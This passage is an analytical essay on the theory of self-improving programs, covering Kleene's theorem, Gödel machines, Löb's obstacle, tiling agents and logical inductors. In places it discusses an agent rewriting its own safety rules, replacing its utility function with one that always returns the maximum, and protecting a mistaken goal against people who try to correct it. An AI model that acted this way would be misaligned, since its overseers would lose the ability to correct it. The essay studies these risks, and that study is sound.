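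This gives programs access to their own code. Suppose we want a program that measures its own length. For any text x, let f(x) be a program that has x pasted into it and measures the length of x. Pasting is computable, so the theorem provides a program e that behaves exactly like f(e), which measures the length of e. The same argument works for any task, so a programmer can include "get my own code" as a step in any program and be sure that a program with that behaviour exists.

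The proof resembles the quine. For any program u, let d(u) be the program that runs u on u's own code and then runs the program that u outputs. Let v be a program that turns u into f(d(u)), and let e = d(v). When e runs, it first runs v on v's own code, which produces f(d(v)). Since d(v) is e, this output is f(e), which e then runs.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that e is useful. If f makes every program add one to its answer, the only programs that behave the same before and after are those that never give an answer.

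### A program that tries to improve itself

In their July 2026 paper on self-reference, Zhang and colleagues (not the group that made the Darwin Gödel Machine) build on Kleene's theorem. Their program recovers its own code and simulates it for at most T steps. It then evaluates the record of the simulation, modifies the code accordingly and outputs the result as its successor, which repeats the process. The limit T is necessary because some programs never stop, so a full simulation of them wouldn't either.

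Their equation for this program contains a small error. They apply Kleene's theorem with f(x) as the modified version of x, so the equation literally means that the program behaves exactly like its own improved version, and the improvement changes nothing. Instead, f(x) should be a program that carries out the three steps on x. This is easy to fix, and their main proofs use a quine-like layout that doesn't depend on the equation.

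The self-simulation also provides little information, because a general simulator needs at least one step of its own for every step it simulates. If the program begins by simulating itself for a million steps, the simulated copy spends all million steps simulating another copy, so the simulation never shows the program evaluating or modifying anything. A practical version would have to simulate the part of the program that does other work, such as solving test problems.

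Zhang and colleagues prove that such a program can change any part of itself, including the part that makes the changes. That part is the hardest to replace, because a program can't safely overwrite the instructions it is executing. But it can store a new version as inactive data, set the next run to start from that version, and overwrite the old one once nothing uses it.

They call this result completeness, because a finite series of changes leads from any such program to any other program. But the proof chooses the modification rule to suit the target program, and in the last step the rule simply outputs that program. A real program has one rule at a time, which determines its next version. If the rule is to change nothing, the program stays the same forever. So completeness doesn't show that a program would reach a better version.

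Zhang and colleagues also conclude that a safety rule written into the program is not guaranteed to survive, and that a guarantee would require enforcement from somewhere the program cannot write to. The rule may survive anyway, because the program may never use a modification that changes it.

Their converse result is that a program with complete control over its own code must have a two-part structure. Suppose a program can work out and make any edit to any part of itself. One possible edit is to change nothing, which requires the program to output its complete code. No part of a finite program can be an exact copy of the whole, because a part is shorter. The program must therefore store a description of the rest of itself, along with machinery to expand that description, as the quine does.

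This proof assumes that nothing outside the program supplies its code. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents, for example, get their code by opening their own source files, so they don't need a quine. Zhang and colleagues reply that such a system isn't autonomous, because it depends on outside support. That is true, but the support here is a command for reading files, which needs no human help and hardly slows the loop. The proof also requires that the program can change every part of itself. A program with a small core it couldn't rewrite might still improve enormously without meeting that requirement.

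### The introspection threshold

Zhang and colleagues suggest that self-improving AI has an "introspection threshold", similar to von Neumann's threshold for machines that build machines. It is a level of self-knowledge below which errors accumulate and progress stalls or reverses. Once a system passes it, each round of improvement can lead to another without human intervention.

The argument uses two kinds of self-description. The theorems are about structural self-description, which is whether a program can recover its own code. The conjecture about AI is mostly about functional self-description, which is whether a system can predict how it behaves, where it goes wrong and what a change would do. A quine has a perfect structural description of itself but no functional one, so proofs about structural self-description don't establish that AI needs the functional kind.

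| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Programs can obtain and use their own code | Proved |
| In a program of the right form, no part is locked against change | Proved in the formal model |
| A self-contained program that can direct any change to itself needs a description and a way to expand it | Proved in the formal model |
| Self-modification can continue only in systems that start with such a structure | Conjectured |
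| Language models need good functional self-knowledge to keep improving themselves | Conjectured |
| Present language models don't have enough of it | A judgement based on a review of experiments |

Even if the conjecture is right, crossing the threshold wouldn't guarantee progress. Zhang and colleagues accept that the outcome would still depend on the evaluation, the modifications and the goal. They also leave open whether the threshold is sharp or gradual.

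### What language models know about themselves

The experiments they review, mostly from 2022 to 2025, found some real self-knowledge in models. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) showed that larger models were better at judging their own answers. Ferrando and colleagues (2025) found internal signals that distinguish people and things a model knows about from those it doesn't. Changing these signals changed how often the model made things up, so the signals help produce its behaviour. Betley and colleagues (2025) showed that models could accurately describe tendencies they picked up in extra training, such as a preference for risk.

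It is less clear whether models have any special access to themselves or just infer what they are like, as an outside observer could. Binder and colleagues (2025) found that a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on that behaviour did. But Song and colleagues (2025) studied 21 models and found no such advantage when models judged language. After accounting for similarity between models, a model's reports matched its own internal probabilities no better than they matched another model's. In related work, models could often tell how much randomness their output settings allowed, but they were no better at judging their own settings than another model's.

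Other studies found that models could monitor only a small part of their internal activity, and that even the best models in 2024 performed well below humans on tests that included recognising their own output. AI graders that were better at recognising their own writing also favoured their own answers more strongly.

Zhang and colleagues call this mixture "quasi-introspection", which seems a fair summary of the studies. But many of the models are now old, and newer ones may do better. A more basic problem is that these experiments measure only self-knowledge. They can show that models fall short of the proposed standard, but they don't test whether more self-knowledge makes a system better at improving itself.

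### Does improvement require self-knowledge?

Evolution is the best evidence against the conjecture. Bacteria can't predict what a mutation will do to them, yet people descend from simple cells. Cells have something like von Neumann's structure, since they both follow the instructions in their genes and copy them. But von Neumann noted that a gene probably contains only "general cues" rather than a complete description of the organism. Evolution is therefore consistent with lasting improvement requiring heritable instructions, but not with it requiring a system that understands itself.

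Zhang and colleagues could answer that their theorem covers only changes that a system works out for itself, not blind mutations. They also place blind change below von Neumann's threshold, where machines degenerate. This is wrong because von Neumann's own example of a machine above the threshold includes random mutations that offspring inherit.

A better answer is that evolution was extremely slow. Suppose one random change in 1,000 helps, and testing a change takes an hour. A blind search then finds an improvement about every six weeks. If a system understands itself well enough that one in ten of its proposed changes helps, it finds an improvement about every ten hours. Self-knowledge could therefore make the search 100 times faster without being a threshold, since each increase in it would speed up the search a little.

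Language models also show that having a complete description of a system isn't the same as understanding it. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 30 billion parameters fits into a 60-gigabyte file, which a computer can copy exactly in minutes. The computer stores the weights as a finite string of digits, so Kleene's theorem applies to a program together with its weights just as it does to any other program. Zhang and colleagues argue that self-reference through weights can only be approximate, because weights are numbers rather than symbols and rounding errors would build up, but copying the stored digits adds no error.

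A model can't read its whole weight file at once, because the file is far longer than the text it can take in. An AI agent with access to the file could still write programs to analyse it, or run copies of the model on test problems. The difficult part is working out which of the file's 30 billion numbers to change, and why.

The system also doesn't have to judge its own changes. When AlphaEvolve searches for faster algorithms, measurements show which candidates are faster, whether or not Gemini understands itself. Zhang and colleagues reply that although an outside reward can replace the evaluator, the system still needs access to its own code to make the changes, and it still depends on an outside judge. But that judge can be a stopwatch or a proof checker, so the judging need not involve people.

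Getting rid of such a judge is harder than passing its tests. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* illustrates this with a teacher who answers questions about whole numbers. The learner knows that the teacher has secretly chosen some of the last three binary digits, and answers 1 if an odd number of the chosen digits are 1, and 0 otherwise. If the learner asks about 1, 2 and 4, it learns which digits were chosen and never needs the teacher again. If it asks about 3, 5 and 6 instead, two rules can still fit all three answers, because the answer for 6 follows from the other two. A system that had passed all three tests could still be wrong about 1. To know when it could stop asking, it would have to know what kind of rule to expect, and no general method can extract that kind of knowledge from arbitrary programs.

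To test the conjecture, researchers could have an agent try to improve both itself and a different agent of equal ability, with the same number of attempts and the same access to code and test results. If self-knowledge matters, the agent should do better on itself. If it does equally well on both, general skill at understanding AI systems is probably what matters, and a system could also apply that skill to successors quite unlike itself.

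### What no amount of rewriting can do

The same paper proves a limit on self-modification that applies whether or not a system understands itself. If a system revises itself using only computation and a fixed source of information, any yes-or-no task it learns to solve for every possible input is one that some ordinary program could already solve, given the same source and unlimited time. That program could simulate the system's entire history, including each replacement of its improver, and then run the final version.

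For example, no ordinary program can determine for every program whether it will eventually stop, so no ordinary program can rewrite itself into one that can, however many revisions it makes. Finite training data doesn't help either, because the original program could have contained the same data.

Chen and colleagues cite this result in their survey to argue, fairly, that "recursively self-improving" and "unboundedly self-improving" are different claims. But the result doesn't support their further claim that internal revision can't produce the qualitative jump that accounts of RSI assume. Those accounts require machines that solve ordinary problems much better than people do, not a machine that can tell whether every program stops, and the theorem doesn't limit how good machines can get at ordinary problems.

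Membership in the class doesn't depend on speed or memory. A program that would need longer than the age of the universe to find the best move in a chess position belongs to the same class as one that finds it in a second. The theorem allows a change from the first program to the second, which would be an enormous gain in ability.

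## Can a system prove that changing itself is an improvement?

A system can prove that some changes to itself are improvements, but no method can recognise every good change. Proof is hardest when the change is a new version that will make its own decisions by proof, because a system of logic can't in general prove that everything it proves is true. In practice, self-improving systems test their changes instead, which is much easier but leaves some risk each time that the change isn't an improvement.

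### The Gödel machine

The best-known design for self-improvement by proof is the Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist at the Swiss institute IDSIA, described in *Gödel Machines* (2003). It is a program with two parts. The problem solver deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning program. The proof searcher looks for a way to rewrite the program, including the proof searcher itself, together with a proof that the rewrite is worth making.

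A proof has to start from axioms, which are statements the machine accepts without proof. The Gödel machine's axioms cover:

- its hardware, including how each instruction changes its memory
- the rewards it can receive and the cost of its computations and actions
- the environment, as far as the designers know or assume how it behaves
- standard mathematics, including probability theory
- its own initial code, which it can contain without circularity, as Kleene's theorem guarantees
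- its goal, in the form of a utility function, which assigns a value to each outcome. This is typically the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life.

The proof searcher runs many small programs that write proofs, and gives shorter programs more time. They can add a line to a proof only by copying an axiom, applying a rule of logic or recording what is in the machine's memory, so they can't produce an invalid proof. The machine rewrites itself as soon as one of them proves this "target theorem":

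u(switch at time t) > u(do not switch at time t)

Here u is the expected utility according to the machine's current goal. The machine can either switch to the proposed rewrite or keep its present code, which goes on looking for other rewrites. The time t is slightly in the future because checking the proof takes a moment. The proof only has to show which side is larger, not calculate either value. Schmidhuber gives the example of doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher, which may be easy to justify if making the change takes very little time.

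Schmidhuber calls every rewrite that passes this test globally optimal, because the test compares making the rewrite now with waiting, including all the rewrites the machine might find later. Suppose one rewrite would add 10 units of reward but prevent any further rewrites, while waiting a day would lead to another that adds 50. A program that takes every improvement it finds would accept the 10 and lose the chance to gain 50. A Gödel machine would have to prove that making the first rewrite now is better than waiting. That statement is false, so the machine can't prove it if its axioms are true.

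### What the optimality claim leaves out

"Globally optimal" here means better than whatever the present program would otherwise have done, not the best possible program. A rewrite that saves one second a year could qualify if the searcher would never have found anything else.

The machine must also ignore every improvement it can't prove. The logician Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms that a program can list and that includes basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Schmidhuber replies that humans can't do much either if a rewrite's usefulness has no proof, but this isn't convincing, because people often adopt new training methods based on experiments. A Gödel machine could use the same experiments, but only if its axioms specified how likely past results are to carry over to new cases.

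The search for a proof can also take too long. Schmidhuber proves that it takes at most a constant factor longer than the fastest suitable proof-writing program, but the constant can be enormous. If the programming language has 10 instructions and the program is 20 instructions long, the factor is around 10²⁰. Even if the program needs only 1,000 steps, a computer that performs a billion steps per second could take about three million years to find and finish running it. Yampolskiy concludes that this kind of search is impractical. The objection is weaker now that language models can propose proofs far more efficiently than a blind search, but somebody still has to express "better at AI research" as a statement that a program can prove.

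The conclusion of a proof can also be false if the axioms are false. Schmidhuber's optimality theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but consistent axioms can still be false. If they state that a lever always gives a reward, and the real lever breaks after a week, the machine could correctly deduce from them that it should become a program that only presses the lever. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) makes the related point that agents based on proof have to assume in advance how likely different environments are. While it can be nearly certain that two pieces of code give the same results, a proof that a change will earn more money depends on assumptions about customers.

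In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, Schmidhuber wrote that no practical Gödel machine existed yet, and that building one would probably require carefully choosing the axioms and proof searcher.

### Why no procedure can judge every program

Even with true axioms and unlimited time, no procedure can decide for every pair of programs which is better. This follows from Rice's theorem, which applies to any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can determine, for every program, whether it has such a property.

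No such procedure can exist, because it could also determine whether any given program eventually stops, which is impossible. Suppose an old program gives the wrong answer to some question, and the procedure can always determine whether a new program does better. Take any program P, and write a new program that first runs P and then, if P stops, gives the right answer. The new program is better if and only if P stops, so the procedure's result would show whether P stops. Zhang and colleagues prove a similar result for their self-improving programs.

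But a program that judges other programs can still be right about many of them if it is allowed to leave some cases undecided. For example, suppose a program adds the whole numbers from 1 to n one at a time. A short proof shows that n(n + 1)/2 always gives the same result. For n = 1,000,000, the formula replaces about a million additions with three operations. A self-improving system could prove thousands of such changes correct without being able to judge every program.

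Schmidhuber adds that Rice's theorem concerns infinitely many possible inputs, whereas a real machine receives only finitely many in its lifetime. The theorem therefore doesn't make it impossible to check a change to such a machine, but checking is still difficult, because an input of just 100 binary digits has about 10³⁰ possible values, too many to try one by one.

### Löb's theorem

The next difficulty arises when a system reasons about its own proofs. Let T be a set of axioms and rules, and let φ be any statement. T "trusts itself about φ" if it proves the statement "if T proves φ, then φ is true". In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved that T meets this seemingly modest condition only if T also proves φ.

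The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself, much as a quine does:

1. Let L be the sentence "if T proves L, then φ is true".
2. Suppose T proves L. T can check that proof, so it also proves "T proves L". From these two statements, T proves φ. T can follow this reasoning too, so it proves "if T proves L, then T proves φ".
3. Now suppose that T trusts itself about φ. Together with step 2, this gives a proof in T of "if T proves L, then φ is true". But that sentence is L, so T proves L.
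4. By step 2, T therefore proves φ.

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) states that a proof system T can prove "if T proves X, then X is true" only when T already proves X. If T could prove this for every X, it would prove every statement, including 0 = 1.

The problem also arises outside mathematics. Most models of agents in game theory and computer science use the standard logics of knowledge and belief. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that these logics become inconsistent once they can express sentences like L, and offers two replacements that avoid this.

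### Approving a successor

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, show how Löb's theorem gets in the way of self-improvement. Their agent has a safe default action, such as doing nothing. A clever but untrusted component can suggest another action, along with a proof that its expected utility is at least as high as the default's. The agent checks the proof and takes the suggested action if the proof is valid, or the default action if it isn't.

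Now suppose the suggestion is to build a successor with the same design and an equally good default. The successor will either take its default action or act on a proof that another action is at least as good. To approve the successor, the agent must be able to infer that an action is at least as good as the default from the fact that the successor has proved it. If both use the same axioms, the agent must prove from those axioms that any such proof has a true conclusion. By Löb's theorem, it can do so only if the axioms already prove that every possible action is at least as good as the default, which would make the default the worst action available.

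This is the "Löbian obstacle". The agent can verify any proof it is given, but it can't verify that whatever its successor proves later will be true. It couldn't justify leaving its own code alone either, since in this model that amounts to building an identical successor. The agent could avoid the problem by working out all the successor's decisions in advance, but then the successor would hardly be more capable, so an intelligence explosion requires agents that can approve successors whose choices they can't predict.

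Adding an axiom that everything its successor proves is true makes the system inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares illustrate the danger with the "procrastination paradox". Suppose an agent wants someone to press a button but doesn't care when. It reasons that if it doesn't press the button now, its future self will either press it or have proof that it will be pressed later, so waiting is fine. It reasons the same way every day, so it never presses the button. With ordinary axioms, the agent can't prove that waiting is fine, so it presses the button.

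Fallenstein and Soares argue that Gödel machines face the same obstacle. Before making a rewrite, the machine must prove a target theorem that the rewrite is better than staying the same, but it can't prove that its own axioms are consistent. If they were inconsistent, the unchanged machine could prove anything and might approve the best possible rewrite. The machine can't rule this out, so it can't prove that the rewrite it's considering is strictly better. They conclude that this blocks every rewrite, which seems too strong. If a rewrite earned the highest possible reward from the first moment, waiting could only lose time, whatever the unchanged machine did later. But most useful rewrites wouldn't earn the highest possible reward immediately.

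### Tiling agents

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the obstacle in a 2013 draft on "tiling agents", agents that approve successors like themselves, generation after generation, the way identical tiles cover a floor. Fallenstein and Soares explain that the simplest solution is for each generation to trust a weaker one. Let T₀ be the standard axioms of set theory. T₁ is T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ adds the same assumption about T₁, and so on.

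An agent that uses T₇ can approve a successor that uses T₆, because Löb's theorem doesn't rule out trusting a weaker system. That successor can approve one that uses T₅. After seven rewrites the agents reach T₀ and can't approve any more in this way. Starting with T₁₀₀₀ raises the limit to 1,000 rewrites but doesn't remove it. Each generation can also prove less than its parent, even though the process is meant to be self-improvement.

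Another construction in the 2013 draft allows endless rewrites, but the first agent must believe that standard set theory contains a contradiction. Fallenstein later found an infinite sequence of systems in which each system proves only true statements and trusts the next. The trust covers statements that a computer could check for each moment in turn, such as "up to time t, the AI has not destroyed the world". Fallenstein and Soares use this sequence to let an agent approve unlimited rewrites if the agent gives less and less weight to rewards in the distant future. But the method works only for goals that fit this form, and they still called a fully satisfying solution an open problem.

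In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), Nik Weaver instead suggests letting the successor think but not act. For a program that modifies itself, this could mean restricting which parts of its code it may rewrite. That makes the successor easier to trust, but removes some of the freedom that makes self-modification powerful.

Fallenstein and Soares's *Vingean Reflection*, whose title refers to Vinge, describes the broader aim as an agent reasoning reliably about future versions of itself that may be far more intelligent. A chess spectator can expect Deep Blue to win without guessing its moves. A tiling agent must similarly trust a successor it can't predict, but it needs a proof to justify that trust.

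### Probability instead of proof

An agent could also settle for high confidence instead of proof. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) describe a "logical inductor", a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes. The probabilities work like market prices for shares that pay $1 if a statement is true. A program is a logical inductor if no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits at its prices while risking only a limited loss. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that such programs exist.

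In the long run, a logical inductor trusts its future beliefs. *Logical Induction* (2016), the full account of the theory, gives the example of a program that now assigns a low probability to a statement. On the condition that the program will later be more than 95 per cent sure of the statement, the probability it assigns now is at least 95 per cent.

Paradoxical sentences don't undermine this trust. One example is "on day n, this program will give this sentence a probability below 50 per cent", which is false if the program gives it a probability of 50 per cent or more and true if it gives a lower one. For sentences like this, the program's probabilities approach 50 per cent as n grows. The self-trust result holds only if the program doesn't learn its exact future probabilities, because it could use them to correct its future self.

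Logical inductors also partly get around the halting problem. They can't decide whether every program stops, but if a sequence of programs that all stop can be efficiently generated by another program, they learn to predict that those programs will stop. If its axioms are consistent, a logical inductor also learns to assign a high probability to their not producing a contradiction within any given period.

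This is more useful than a logic that can't trust itself, but it isn't yet a method for approving rewrites. The guarantees hold in the limit, with poor bounds on how long they take to apply. The program uses its computing power inefficiently and doesn't make decisions. The theorem also concerns the same program at a later time, whereas a successor may have a completely different design. Using probabilities doesn't automatically avoid the procrastination paradox either. Fallenstein and Soares report that an earlier probabilistic system had the problem in almost the same form as systems based on proof.

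*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) extends the idea to agents that make decisions. Its agents choose whatever action they would have committed to before they knew their situation. Under certain strong assumptions, such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. In the most detailed version, a modification can change the agent's response to only one situation, and the agent has to know how good its best future action will be before it knows what that action is. The result is also about stability rather than improvement, since it describes agents that see no reason to change how they make decisions.

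### Do goals survive self-modification?

A system's goals can change as it becomes more capable. In 2008 the American computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that sufficiently intelligent agents would try to keep their goals from changing, because an agent is more likely to achieve its current goal if its future versions pursue the same one.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, found that this depends on how the agent values its future. They imagine an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives rewards for winning. Because of a bug, it can also type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1, the maximum. Suppose it would otherwise win 60 per cent of its games, but would stop trying and lose every game after the change:

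| How the agent judges the future | Value of keeping its goal | Value of changing it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| By whatever goal it will have then | 0.6 | 1 | It changes its goal |
| By its current goal, without foreseeing that it will play differently | 0.6 | 0.6 | It may change its goal, since it sees no difference |
| By its current goal, foreseeing that it will stop trying to win | 0.6 | 0 | It keeps its goal |

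Everitt and colleagues prove that the ability to self-modify is harmless only for the third kind of agent. Their proof holds even if the agent can modify itself in any way at any time. The Gödel machine is this kind of agent, because the target theorem uses the machine's current utility function and accounts for what the new code would do.

Omohundro's argument therefore holds for agents that plan well and judge the future by their present goals, but not for every intelligent system. The proof also assumes that the agent chooses optimally according to its beliefs. A real agent could accidentally damage its goals while trying to make itself faster. A language model has no line of code that specifies its goal, so it would be hard for the model, or anyone else, to prove that its successor has the same goal.

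Goal preservation isn't always desirable either, because an agent that protects its goal will protect a mistaken one just as firmly and might resist people who try to correct it.

### Testing instead of proving

Zhang and colleagues note that current systems, even those named after the Gödel machine, replace its proofs with statistical evidence. Yampolskiy cites Eric Nivel and Kristinn Thórisson, who argued that experiments are the only practical approach to self-programming. Tests have the advantage of needing no axioms about how the world works. If a new version fixes more software errors than the old one on a large and varied set of tasks, that is good evidence of an improvement, even if nobody can explain it.

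But tests leave some risk, and the risk builds up over many changes. Suppose each change has a 99 per cent chance of being safe and the risks are independent. The chance that 100 changes are all safe is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. For 1,000 changes, it is about 1 in 23,000. To have a 99 per cent chance that all 100 are safe, each would need about a 99.99 per cent chance of being safe.

Tests can hardly provide that much confidence. If a modified program fails in one situation in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 trials for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure. The trials also have to resemble the situations the program will meet in use, which is difficult if its successors do things no earlier program could. These limits are the best argument for proof. Fallenstein and Soares expect self-improving systems to use some kind of formal logic whenever they need very high confidence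 in a property of a successor's code.

The 37 per cent figure depends on the risks being independent. If every change carries a 1 per cent risk, the chance that all 100 are safe could be anything from 0 to 99 per cent, depending on how the risks are related. It would be 99 per cent if the changes were either all harmful or all safe, depending on whether the tests had a single hidden flaw. Harm would then be less likely than with independent risks, but if it occurred, every change would be harmful.

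The calculation also assumes that nobody corrects mistakes. If later checks catch and reverse nine out of ten harmful changes before they do damage, the remaining risk per change falls to 0.1 per cent, and the chance of making 100 changes safely rises to about 90 per cent. This works only if the changes don't damage the checks themselves.

A system could therefore use proofs to protect its checks and use tests for everything else. For example, it could prove that a rewrite leaves the code for undoing changes intact, then run tests to find out whether the rewrite makes it a better programmer.
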